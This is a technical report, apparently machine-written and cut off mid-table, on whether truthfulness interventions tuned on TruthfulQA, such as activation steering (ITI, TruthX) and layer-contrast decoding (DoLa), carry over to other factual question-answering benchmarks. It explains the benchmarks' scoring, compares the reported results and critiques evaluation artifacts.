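# Whether truthfulness gains on one benchmark transfer to factual question answering on another

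## What TruthfulQA and factual question sets each measure

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and some of what they write is false. Researchers measure how often this happens with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Since 2021, TruthfulQA has been the usual benchmark for testing methods that aim to make models more truthful, and researchers often tune the methods on it as well. A method that does well on TruthfulQA may or may not help a model answer a question about a painter's date of birth. Whether it helps depends largely on what each benchmark measures, and benchmarks labeled "factuality" differ more than the shared label suggests.

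### TruthfulQA and the imitative falsehood

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguish two reasons a model can give a false answer. One is that it failed to learn something from its training text. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, could not reliably multiply 1241 by 123. The other is that it learned to repeat a false claim that people often write, which Lin and colleagues call an imitative falsehood. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis, a common claim on the internet.

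TruthfulQA contains 817 questions designed to draw out false answers that some people would give, in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and politics. The researchers first drafted questions, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, without testing them first. So a little over half of the benchmark consists of questions selected because one model from 2020 had trouble with them.

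In TruthfulQA, a claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. But an answer counts as truthful as long as it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A human participant with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question gave true answers 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the best model that Lin and colleagues tested.

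Lin and colleagues' most striking result was that bigger models did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it shatters into a million pieces, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. To test whether the phrasing of the questions, rather than the misconceptions in them, caused the decline, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Bigger models did better on these matched controls. This is decent evidence that the original questions led the models of 2021 to imitate human misconceptions, although Lin and colleagues concede that subtler weaknesses of meaning are harder to rule out. The wording of the options in the multiple-choice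 version may also contain clues to the answers.

### Ranking answers and writing them

Researchers score TruthfulQA in two ways. In the generation task, the model writes a full-sentence answer and a judge marks it. In the multiple-choice task, researchers append each of the question's reference answers to the question and measure the probability the model assigns to that answer, without having the model write anything. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question.

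In an example with invented options and probabilities, the knuckle question has two true answers on its list ("Nothing in particular happens" and "Your joints make a popping sound") and two false ones ("You may develop arthritis" and "Your fingers will swell"). The model gives the true answers probabilities of 0.020 and 0.010 and the false ones 0.035 and 0.015. Real probabilities for whole sentences are much smaller.

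MC1 sets a single true answer against the false ones and awards a point if the true answer has the highest probability. With "Nothing in particular happens" as the true option, arthritis wins by 0.035 to 0.020, and the question scores 0. The benchmark score is the percentage of questions won. MC2 uses all the true answers and gives partial credit, namely their share of the total probability:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{0.020 + 0.010}{0.020 + 0.010 + 0.035 + 0.015} = 0.375$$

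If a method lowers the probability of the arthritis answer from 0.035 to 0.021 and changes nothing else, MC2 rises to about 0.45. MC1 stays at 0 because arthritis is still the most probable answer on the list, and a user who asks the question may well still be told about arthritis. A gain in MC2 therefore reflects a real change in the model's probabilities but need not change any written answer. Ranking also doesn't require the model to come up with the answer itself, because the answer is already on the list.

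The main score for written answers is true\*informative, which Li and colleagues describe as the product of a truthfulness score and an informativeness score. "You may develop arthritis" is informative but false, so it scores 0 × 1 = 0. "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. "Nothing in particular happens" is both, so it scores 1 × 1 = 1. The informativeness score is meant to stop a model from scoring well by refusing every question.

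A model's true\*informative score depends on whether one multiplies truth by informativeness for each answer or multiplies their averages for the whole benchmark. The best model in the study by Lin and colleagues gave true answers 58% of the time. About 21% of its answers were both true and informative, and 42% were false but informative, so 63% were informative in all. Multiplying the averages gives 58% × 63%, or about 37%, well above the 21% found by scoring each answer. True\*informative scores from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both used the same calculation.

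People now rarely grade the answers themselves. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label answers true or false. Its labels matched those of human raters 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training data. Li and colleagues later checked the automated judges by hand on answers from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

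### The usual target benchmarks

The other question sets test a model's factual knowledge. Researchers mostly use them for closed-book question answering, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). The model gets the question without any documents and has to answer from what it has stored. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (2022) compares this to a student taking a closed-book exam.

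Two of the standard sets were originally built to test whether a system can find an answer in a text. One of them, *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), uses real, anonymised queries that people had typed into Google, rather than questions written to trip up a machine. An annotator looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and marked a long answer (typically a paragraph) and a short one (such as a name), or recorded that the page had none.

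For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Enthusiasts wrote the questions, which tend to include several clues. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For both sets, a script usually marks closed-book answers by checking whether the model's short answer matches a stored one.

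*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, used closed-book Natural Questions and TriviaQA to estimate how much factual knowledge a model's weights hold, and found that accuracy rose smoothly with model size. In the same year, Lin and colleagues found that truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell with model size.

MMLU is an exam of 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. A typical question, used as the sample in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), is about the state and colour of bromine at standard temperature and pressure and has four options. The model must pick the correct letter, and blind guessing scores about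 25%. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) still treats MMLU as a standard test and analyses the item-by-item results of 4,272 models on it.

SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Wei and colleagues considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for current models. They hired trainers to write harder questions, each with a single answer that would not change over time. The trainers saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and it stayed only if the two trainers' answers agreed. Another model grades the tested model's answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues estimate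 that about 3% of the items are faulty.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers and too many questions about dates, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing topics and answer types, and reconciling sources that disagreed, and they gave numerical answers an acceptable range. As they repaired the answer key, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, rose from 54.0 to 58.4, which suggests that some answers previously marked wrong were correct. They then dropped questions that all of their reference models could answer, to keep the test hard, and the score fell to 55.6.

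SimpleQA and TruthfulQA each kept questions that a particular model failed. TruthfulQA looked for these failures among popular misconceptions, while the failures in SimpleQA mostly involve obscure facts.

### Where current models stand

Haas and colleagues list TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated, so scores are now too high to distinguish good models from better ones. Perhaps for that reason, TruthfulQA scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. But most research on truthfulness methods used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which started with much lower scores. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, started at 32.5%.

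Models still differ in their scores on SimpleQA Verified. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.6, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% plain accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for its predecessor. The share of questions missed fell by nearly two fifths, but the developer reported these figures itself, and they are ten months old.

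Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, where the research institute publishes its own runs, shows how much a score can depend on the prompt. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction telling models to guess and retired the scores measured without it. Refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%, so the older and newer scores are not comparable. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions.

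### Two questions, two kinds of failure

Put the knuckle question next to one from SimpleQA Verified: on what day, month and year was the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born? (24 June 1896.)

A model that says cracking your knuckles causes arthritis has very likely read the correct answer many times. But it has also read the myth, which is the more likely continuation. Because the model could give either answer, a method can help by lowering the probability of things people commonly say or raising the probability of what a careful reference work would say.

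The date of Racim's birth appears on few pages, and there is no popular myth about it for the model to repeat. If the date is not in the model's weights, the model will produce a plausible date from the period, and adjusting its preferences will not add the correct one. The best it can do is decline to answer. Supplying the information from outside does help. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools such as search.

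This would predict that gains on TruthfulQA do little for SimpleQA, which seems right as a first guess. But the distinction is less clear than the two examples suggest. Wei and colleagues asked models the same SimpleQA questions 100 times each and found that the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely it was to be correct. So models do have some usable signal about obscure facts, and they may sometimes give a wrong answer even though they have learned the right one. The room for improvement without new information depends on how many errors are of this kind, which has to be measured.

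### What counts as transfer

In this report, an intervention is any change researchers make to a model to improve its truthfulness, whether to its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each word), its decoding (how it picks words), its weights or its prompt. The source benchmark is the question set they use to fit or tune the intervention. A target benchmark is a different question set that they use only to test it. Transfer occurs when an intervention fitted on the source benchmark improves the model's performance on the target benchmark.

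Li and colleagues used labelled answers from TruthfulQA to find directions in a model's activations that are associated with true answers, then pushed the activations in those directions while the model wrote. Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This would still be a result on the source benchmark even if they had fitted the directions on half of the 817 questions and tested on the other half, because the same people wrote both halves for the same purpose. Their evidence on transfer is a "smaller but nonzero" improvement on three other benchmarks.

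The definition uses the word "causes", so testing for transfer requires comparing the same model with and without the intervention, under the same prompt and grading. The jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified can't be used to judge transfer, because too much changed between the two models.

Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of its questions in training or in the prompt. They suspected that scores with examples in the prompt would overstate truthfulness on real tasks. They also warned that a good score does not show that a model will be equally truthful on other kinds of task, "even if we expect some transfer". Fitting an intervention on the benchmark departs from its intended use on models that have not seen the questions.

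Papers sometimes report transfer across models, where an intervention that works on one model also works on another, when a reader would want evidence of transfer across benchmarks. Li and colleagues tried their intervention on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna (another model derived from LLaMA). Success on all three would suggest that the method does not depend on the quirks of one model. But if the test is TruthfulQA each time, the results don't show whether any of the three has become better at answering other factual questions, such as when an Algerian painter lived.

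## Steering activations with a direction learned from TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) is a form of activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it generates text. They learned the vector from TruthfulQA and then tested it on three other benchmarks without refitting anything. Several later papers copied this second test to evaluate other methods.

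### How ITI finds and applies the direction

Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell true answers from false ones. The probes were more accurate than LLaMA-7B's written answers by a margin of 40%. They took this as a sign that the model holds information it fails to use. The margin probably overstates how much information goes unused, because a probe gets 50% by guessing and a model writing its own answers has no such floor.

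To train the probes, they split TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran every pair through the model and recorded the activations at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word).

They trained a separate probe for each attention head in LLaMA-7B. Attention heads are small units that bring in information from earlier words, and the model has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They trained each probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth. Many probes did no better than chance. The best one, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, separated true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy.

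ITI keeps only the K heads with the most accurate probes and leaves the others alone. For each of the chosen heads, Li and colleagues averaged the activations over all the true answers, did the same for the false ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result points from "false" towards "true" in that head's activation space. While the model writes, ITI adds a multiple of this direction to the head's output at every new token:

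$$a'_h = a_h + \alpha \, \sigma_h \, \theta_h$$

Here $a_h$ is the vector that head $h$ would output, and $a'_h$ is the vector that replaces it. For each of the top K heads, $\theta_h$ is the head's truth direction, scaled to length one. For all other heads, it is zero. $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The layer then combines the outputs of all its heads as usual.

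If a head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction (an invented figure), ITI with α = 15 moves the head's output by 15 × 0.2 = 3 units, or fifteen standard deviations. This is a large shift, but ITI applies it to only a small share of the heads.

ITI adds the same vector whether the question concerns a myth about knuckles or a painter's date of birth, so it can't supply a missing fact. Because the vector is constant, Li and colleagues could write it permanently into the model's bias terms (constants that each layer adds anyway) with almost no extra computation.

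### Results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tried a range of values for K and α, using 5% of the questions to find directions and another 5% to compare settings. The true\*informative score rose with strength up to a point and then fell, partly because strong steering makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often. They chose K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15.

For their main comparison of directions, the researchers learned from half of TruthfulQA, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. Steering LLaMA-7B along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised its true\*informative score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Random directions, with the strength tuned separately, raised it to only 31.2%, so the gain comes from this particular direction and not from disturbing the activations in general. The direction given by the weights of the probe,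 a classifier that separates true from false answers, worked much less well than the difference between the averages, reaching 34.8%.

The intervention raised the model's average prediction error on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41, while the random direction raised it to 2.19.

Few-shot prompting, which puts example questions with good answers into the prompt, is much simpler than ITI and did better. When Li and colleagues gave each method 5% of TruthfulQA, or about 41 questions, few-shot prompting scored 49.5%, ITI 43.5%, and full fine-tuning 36.1%. Using few-shot prompting and ITI together gave 51.4%, about two points more than few-shot prompting alone.

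These scores are all for written answers. In multiple choice, ITI raised accuracy only slightly, from 25.7% to 28.8% with the direction learned from half of the questions and to 25.9% with the direction learned from 5% of them. Few-shot prompting alone reached 32.5%, and adding ITI did not change that.

### The transfer test

Li and colleagues then took the directions and settings from TruthfulQA and applied them to LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. They didn't tune prompts, steering strengths or anything else on the new benchmarks.

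MMLU already has answer options. Natural Questions and TriviaQA come with a true answer and no false ones, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to write the "most plausible sounding but false" answer to each question. The model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than GPT-4's invention. Accuracy rose on all three:

- Natural Questions: from 46.6% to 51.3%
- TriviaQA: from 89.6% to 91.1%
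- MMLU: from 35.7% to 40.2%

On Natural Questions, the unmodified model scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing between one true and one false option. The model evidently tended to prefer GPT-4's false answers, and ITI raised its score to roughly chance. Anything that merely weakened the model's preferences would also move its score towards 50%. A random-direction control on this dataset would have shown whether that was happening, but the transfer results don't include one. Weaker preferences would not explain the gains on TriviaQA and MMLU, where the model started well above chance.

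Sampling error is less of a worry. If Li and colleagues used all 3,610 questions they list for Natural Questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.8 points, much smaller than the 4.7-point gain.

*Inference-Time Intervention: Eliciting Truthful Answers from a Language Model* describes the gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA as not large, and concludes that inference-time intervention (ITI) at least does no harm there and may partially transfer. The paper suggests that the gain on MMLU was stronger because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's in form.

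### Does the gain shrink?

ITI doubled Alpaca's score on TruthfulQA, raising it by more than 32 points, while scores on the target benchmarks changed by 1.5 to 4.7 points. These results could be read as a large gain that mostly disappears on other benchmarks.

But the large number is for written answers from a different model, while the small ones are for multiple choice. On multiple choice with LLaMA-7B, ITI gained 3.1 points on TruthfulQA, 4.7 on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU. Only the TriviaQA gain is smaller than the TruthfulQA gain. Because the model was getting just 10.4% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, ITI still removed about 14% of its errors there, compared with about 4% on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice results therefore show no sign that ITI's effect shrank on the other benchmarks.

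I would not go further and say that it grew, because the comparison has several holes.

Li and colleagues write that the directions in the transfer test came from TruthfulQA, but their description of the test doesn't specify whether they learned them from half of the questions, 5% or all of them. The TruthfulQA gain to compare with could therefore be 3.1 points or 0.2. The 3.1-point gain is also uncertain, because with 817 questions each TruthfulQA score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Points aren't directly comparable across the sets either, because TruthfulQA's questions have about four false answers each, MMLU's have three and the GPT-4 versions have one.

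The test's biggest limitation is that it doesn't show whether the 12-point gain in LLaMA-7B's written answers transfers to Natural Questions. It only measures which of two supplied answers the model rates as more likely, whereas a person asking a question wants the model to produce the answer. Gains in written answers might well transfer worse, because answering "I have no comment" can raise a model's truthfulness score on TruthfulQA but counts as a miss in ordinary closed-book question answering.

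### Later methods and the same test

*Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) changed how ITI learns its directions. ITI records activations at the end of a complete answer but intervenes at every token, including when most of the answer hasn't been written. Chen and colleagues instead cut each training answer off at a random point and recorded the activations there. They also trained several probes per head, at right angles to one another, and combined their directions with rapidly falling weights. Together, the changes raised LLaMA-7B's true\*informative score from 29.6% to 50.2%. The random cut-offs alone raised it to 49.7%, nearly all of the gain. Combining the cut-offs with ITI's difference between averages raised it further, to 63.2%.

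On Natural Questions, with false options again written by GPT-4, the score rose from 43.9% to 44.3%. If Chen and colleagues used all 3,610 questions, that is about 14 more correct answers, and the standard error of the baseline score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.439 \times 0.561}{3610}} \approx 0.0083$$

or 0.8 points, twice the size of the gain. Both scores come from the same questions, so a proper test would count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many changed back. The two totals alone can't show that, and on their own they are weak evidence of transfer. Chen and colleagues also don't name the model beside this result. If it was LLaMA-7B, their main model, then its baseline on Natural Questions differed by 2.7 points from the one Li and colleagues measured. Differences in prompts or in GPT-4's false options would then matter more than the intervention did.

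*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) replaces the simple vector with a small neural network that learns to split a model's activations into two compressed representations, one for what the text means and one for whether it is true. TruthX shifts only the second, using the difference between the averages for true and false answers, and converts the shift back into a change to the model's activations. Unlike ITI, it also edits the feed-forward modules, the other main part of each layer. TruthX raised the true\*informative score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, from 31.9% to 65.5%.

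Steering with a fixed strength can also spoil an answer that was going well. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this by monitoring the model as it writes. After each token, probes on 24 heads estimate how likely the answer is to have gone wrong. If the estimate passes a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering proportional to the estimate. This flexible steering with backtracking raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 66.5% to 80.6%. Steering only from the point of detection onwards, without backtracking, gave 62.1%, which is lower than the unsteered model's score.

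For the same model's written answers, Zhang and colleagues reported a starting score of 31.9%, Chen and colleagues 58.6%, and Cheng and colleagues 66.5%. These scores evidently depend so much on the prompt and the judge that they can't be compared between papers. The three starting scores on MC1 are much closer, between 33.4% and 34.6%.

All of these papers repeated the transfer test with directions learned from TruthfulQA, and two ran ITI alongside their own method. The table gives the multiple-choice scores before and after each intervention. The last two rows use MC2, and the others use the percentage of questions on which the true answer ranked first.

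| Intervention and model | Reported by | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, LLaMA-7B | Li and colleagues | 25.7 → 28.8 | 46.6 → 51.3 | 89.6 → 91.1 |
| Truth Forest, LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | Chen and colleagues | 25.6 → 28.8 | 43.9 → 44.3 | no result |
| ITI, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Zhang and colleagues | 34.6 → 34.6 | 54.9 → 57.8 | 66.8 → 66.0 |
| TruthX, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Zhang and colleagues | 34.6 → 54.2 | 54.9 → 59.6 | 66.8 → 66.8 |
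| ITI, Llama-2-7B-Chat (MC2) | Cheng and colleagues | 51.1 → 57.2 | 49.5 → 56.5 | 61.2 → 66.5 |
| Backtracking, Llama-2-7B-Chat (MC2) | Cheng and colleagues | 51.1 → 66.6 | 49.5 → 59.3 | 61.2 → 67.6 |

The earlier finding holds for ITI. In all three papers, its gains on Natural Questions are at least as large as its gains on TruthfulQA. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model started above 50% on Natural Questions and still improved, which is evidence that ITI doesn't merely pull scores towards chance.

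The two stronger methods gained less on Natural Questions and TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA, even though the format is the same throughout. TruthX gained almost 20 points on TruthfulQA, under 5 on Natural Questions and practically nothing on TriviaQA. Backtracking kept more of its gain, with 15.5 points on TruthfulQA, 9.7 on Natural Questions and 6.3 on TriviaQA.

TruthX beat ITI by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA and by 1.8 on Natural Questions. Backtracking beat ITI by 9.4 points on TruthfulQA, 2.8 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA. So most of the progress made on TruthfulQA after ITI didn't carry over to the other two benchmarks. TruthX was only slightly better than ITI on both of them, although its TruthfulQA score would suggest a much larger advantage at recognising true answers in general.

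ITI lowered the same model's TriviaQA score by 0.8 points in one paper and raised it by 5.3 points in another. The two papers used different measures and may have used different false options. I wouldn't conclude that ITI raises or lowers TriviaQA scores until somebody runs both measures on the same options.

Zhang and colleagues also tested FACTOR, a benchmark that checks whether a model prefers a factual continuation of a passage to altered, false ones. TruthX gained about a point or less on the benchmark's three parts, while ITI lost between 11 and 13 points, its worst result in any of these tests. This suggests that a direction learned from short answers to questions can greatly reduce performance on running text. The result calls for some caution because Zhang and colleagues developed TruthX, a competing method, and their copy of ITI gained nothing on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task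 either.

Cheng and colleagues report some much larger gains on other multiple-choice sets, such as a rise from 60.2% to 93.5% on StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending to a short story. These gains don't measure transfer, because the researchers searched for a separate intervention strength for those sets. The figures for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, by contrast, come from the classifier and vectors learned on TruthfulQA.

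All of these transfer tests used the multiple-choice format that Li and colleagues had introduced, so none scored written answers on a target benchmark. This matters because no single setting works best for both ranking and writing answers. Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 1.0 when the model wrote answers and 4.5 when it ranked them. Cheng and colleagues found that different settings maximised MC2 and true\*informative. A gain in ranking on Natural Questions may therefore come from a setting that people wouldn't choose for generating text.

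The tests on other benchmarks also cover few models. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthX on 13 models with TruthfulQA but on only one with the other benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues tested six models with TruthfulQA and one with other benchmarks.

### What two papers from 2026 report beside TruthfulQA

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) steered activations with A-LQR, a method borrowed from control engineering. At each layer, A-LQR measures how far the activations are from a target along the truth direction, then computes a correction that accounts for how later layers will pass it on. They scored written answers on TruthfulQA and also reported scores on MMLU, which they did not tune on, to check whether steering had damaged the model in other ways.

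The researchers meant MMLU as a test for damage, but because they ran each model with and without the intervention, it also works as a test of transfer. They included ITI as well, on models from 2024 that are newer than those in the original paper:

| Model | TruthfulQA, unsteered | With ITI | With A-LQR | MMLU, unsteered | With ITI | With A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 47.5 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
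| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 75.4 |

ITI helped these models much less than it had helped LLaMA-7B. It raised the true\*informative score for two of them and slightly lowered it for the other two. Its gains on MMLU were at most 2.5 points, and several were smaller than the variation between runs.

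A-LQR had much larger effects on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, raising Qwen-2.5-32B's score by 29 points. But that model lost more than 7 points on MMLU, an exam that mostly tests knowledge and reasoning. Qwen-2.5-14B also became much more truthful on TruthfulQA and lost about as many points on MMLU. This loss isn't inevitable, since Llama-3-8B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA with no loss on MMLU.

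*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses steering vectors to choose which heads and neurons to edit, then permanently changes their weights. It measures how often Gemma-2-2B-IT and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct give a true TruthfulQA answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. It also reports average accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics), CodeMMLU (programming) and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), which the paper describes as unrelated tasks chosen to show that the edits leave other abilities intact. The tasks suit that purpose, but a model could maintain its accuracy on all three while getting no better, or even worse, at recalling facts.

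Neither paper's main truthfulness results include Natural Questions, TriviaQA or SimpleQA. MMLU comes closest to a second factual question set, and only Skifstad and colleagues used it. They did test transfer for toxicity, learning directions from one collection of toxic prompts and checking them on a separate collection of online comments. Two papers are too few to describe a year's research.

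## Contrasting a model's layers during decoding

DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") changes how a model picks its next word without altering the model's activations. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *DoLa* as a way to make models more factual without labelled answers. ITI learns a direction from TruthfulQA and may pick up something peculiar to that benchmark. DoLa involves no training, and researchers only choose which layers to compare and where to set a cut-off, so one might expect its gains to transfer well.

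### How DoLa scores a token

A model normally converts only its last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer gives a rough picture of what the model would write if it stopped there. Chuang and colleagues start from the idea that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. In their example, "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later ones. Favouring the tokens whose probability rises most across layers should therefore make the correct answer more likely.

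At every step, DoLa reads the probabilities $q_N$ from the last layer and $q_j$ from each layer $j$ in a candidate set $\mathcal{J}$. It picks the candidate that differs most from the last layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

It then scores each token $x$ by the log ratio of its two probabilities:

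$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to add up to 1. The cut-off α removes tokens to which the last layer gives a very low probability. Chuang and colleagues set it to 0.1, so only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability are kept.

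Here is one step with invented numbers, treating each city as a single token:

| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Log ratio | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Olympia | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0 |

The last layer alone would give "Seattle". The probability of "Olympia" has quadrupled since the early layer, so DoLa makes it four times as likely as "Seattle". The probability of "Tacoma" has grown twentyfold, and it would win without the cut-off, but at 0.02 it is below the required 0.05.

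With DoLa, LLaMA-7B's MC2 score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.6 to 63.8 and its MC1 score from 25.6 to 32.2. On the news part of FACTOR, which gives four continuations of each passage, its accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.0%.

These results don't show that gains transfer between benchmarks, because Chuang and colleagues chose the candidate layers separately for each one. The upper half of LLaMA-7B's layers worked best for TruthfulQA and the lower half for FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues suggest this is because TruthfulQA's options are short and dense with facts, while FACTOR's are long sentences in which most words need no correction.

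### A bonus for long answers

Part of the TruthfulQA gain came from the scoring. To rank a multiple-choice answer, researchers add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task, Chuang and colleagues skipped the final softmax and added up the raw log ratios. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that these ratios were all positive, so each extra token raised the total.

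Suppose a false answer has five tokens and a true one has eight, each with a log-probability of −1. The false answer scores higher, −5 to −8. Adding 10 to every token's score changes the totals to 45 and 72, so the true answer now scores higher, although the added constant carries no information about which answer is correct. This error happens to help on TruthfulQA because the right answer is often the longest.

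Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this by removing the contrast. They shifted LLaMA-7B's last-layer scores so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. MC2 rose from 40.6 to 61.5, almost the same as the 61.8 they measured for DoLa without a softmax.

Restoring the softmax halves LLaMA-7B's MC2 gain over ordinary decoding, from 23.2 points to 11.6. Chuang and colleagues had published both scores in an appendix, 63.8 without the softmax and 52.2 with it. MC1 barely changes, from 32.2 to 31.9. They explained that they skipped the softmax only for this task, because doing so gave better scores.

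Da Silva and colleagues also reached an MC2 of 52.0 with the softmax, but only with the cut-off turned off (α = 0). At α = 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues give, MC2 was 44.1 and MC1 was 25.5, slightly below the unmodified model's 25.7. The gain that remains after the correction is therefore sensitive to α.

Chuang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In an undated poster, they describe DoLa as generalizable to new models and tasks and list fine-tuned models among its successes. Da Silva and colleagues, however, cite two studies in which adding DoLa to fine-tuned models brought little or no benefit.

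The scoring fault probably affects later comparisons too. *LayerCake* (2025), which proposes another way of contrasting layers, reports an MC2 of 64.6 for DoLa on Llama 3 8B. That is close to the 63.4 that Da Silva and colleagues measured for that model without the softmax, and far from the 48.8 they measured with it.

### The retest on ten models

Chuang and colleagues mostly used LLaMA. They also tried MPT-7B, which improved on both benchmarks, and the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, whose accuracy on the news portion of FACTOR fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. Da Silva and colleagues restored the softmax and tested ten models from seven families, released between 2023 and 2024.

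For each model, they tried four sets of candidate layers at α = 0.1, kept the best set, and then tried six values of α from 0 to 0.9. On TruthfulQA, they measured MC1, MC2 and MC3 (which checks whether true answers rank above false ones) and chose settings by MC1. On FACTOR, they measured accuracy on the news part. Because they chose the settings that scored highest on each benchmark, the results should, if anything, overstate DoLa's performance.

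The first three columns of results show scores before and after DoLa. The last column shows FACTOR accuracy with the layers that scored best on TruthfulQA, at α = 0.1.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | FACTOR, tuned on FACTOR | FACTOR, with TruthfulQA's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 | 54 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 | 41 |
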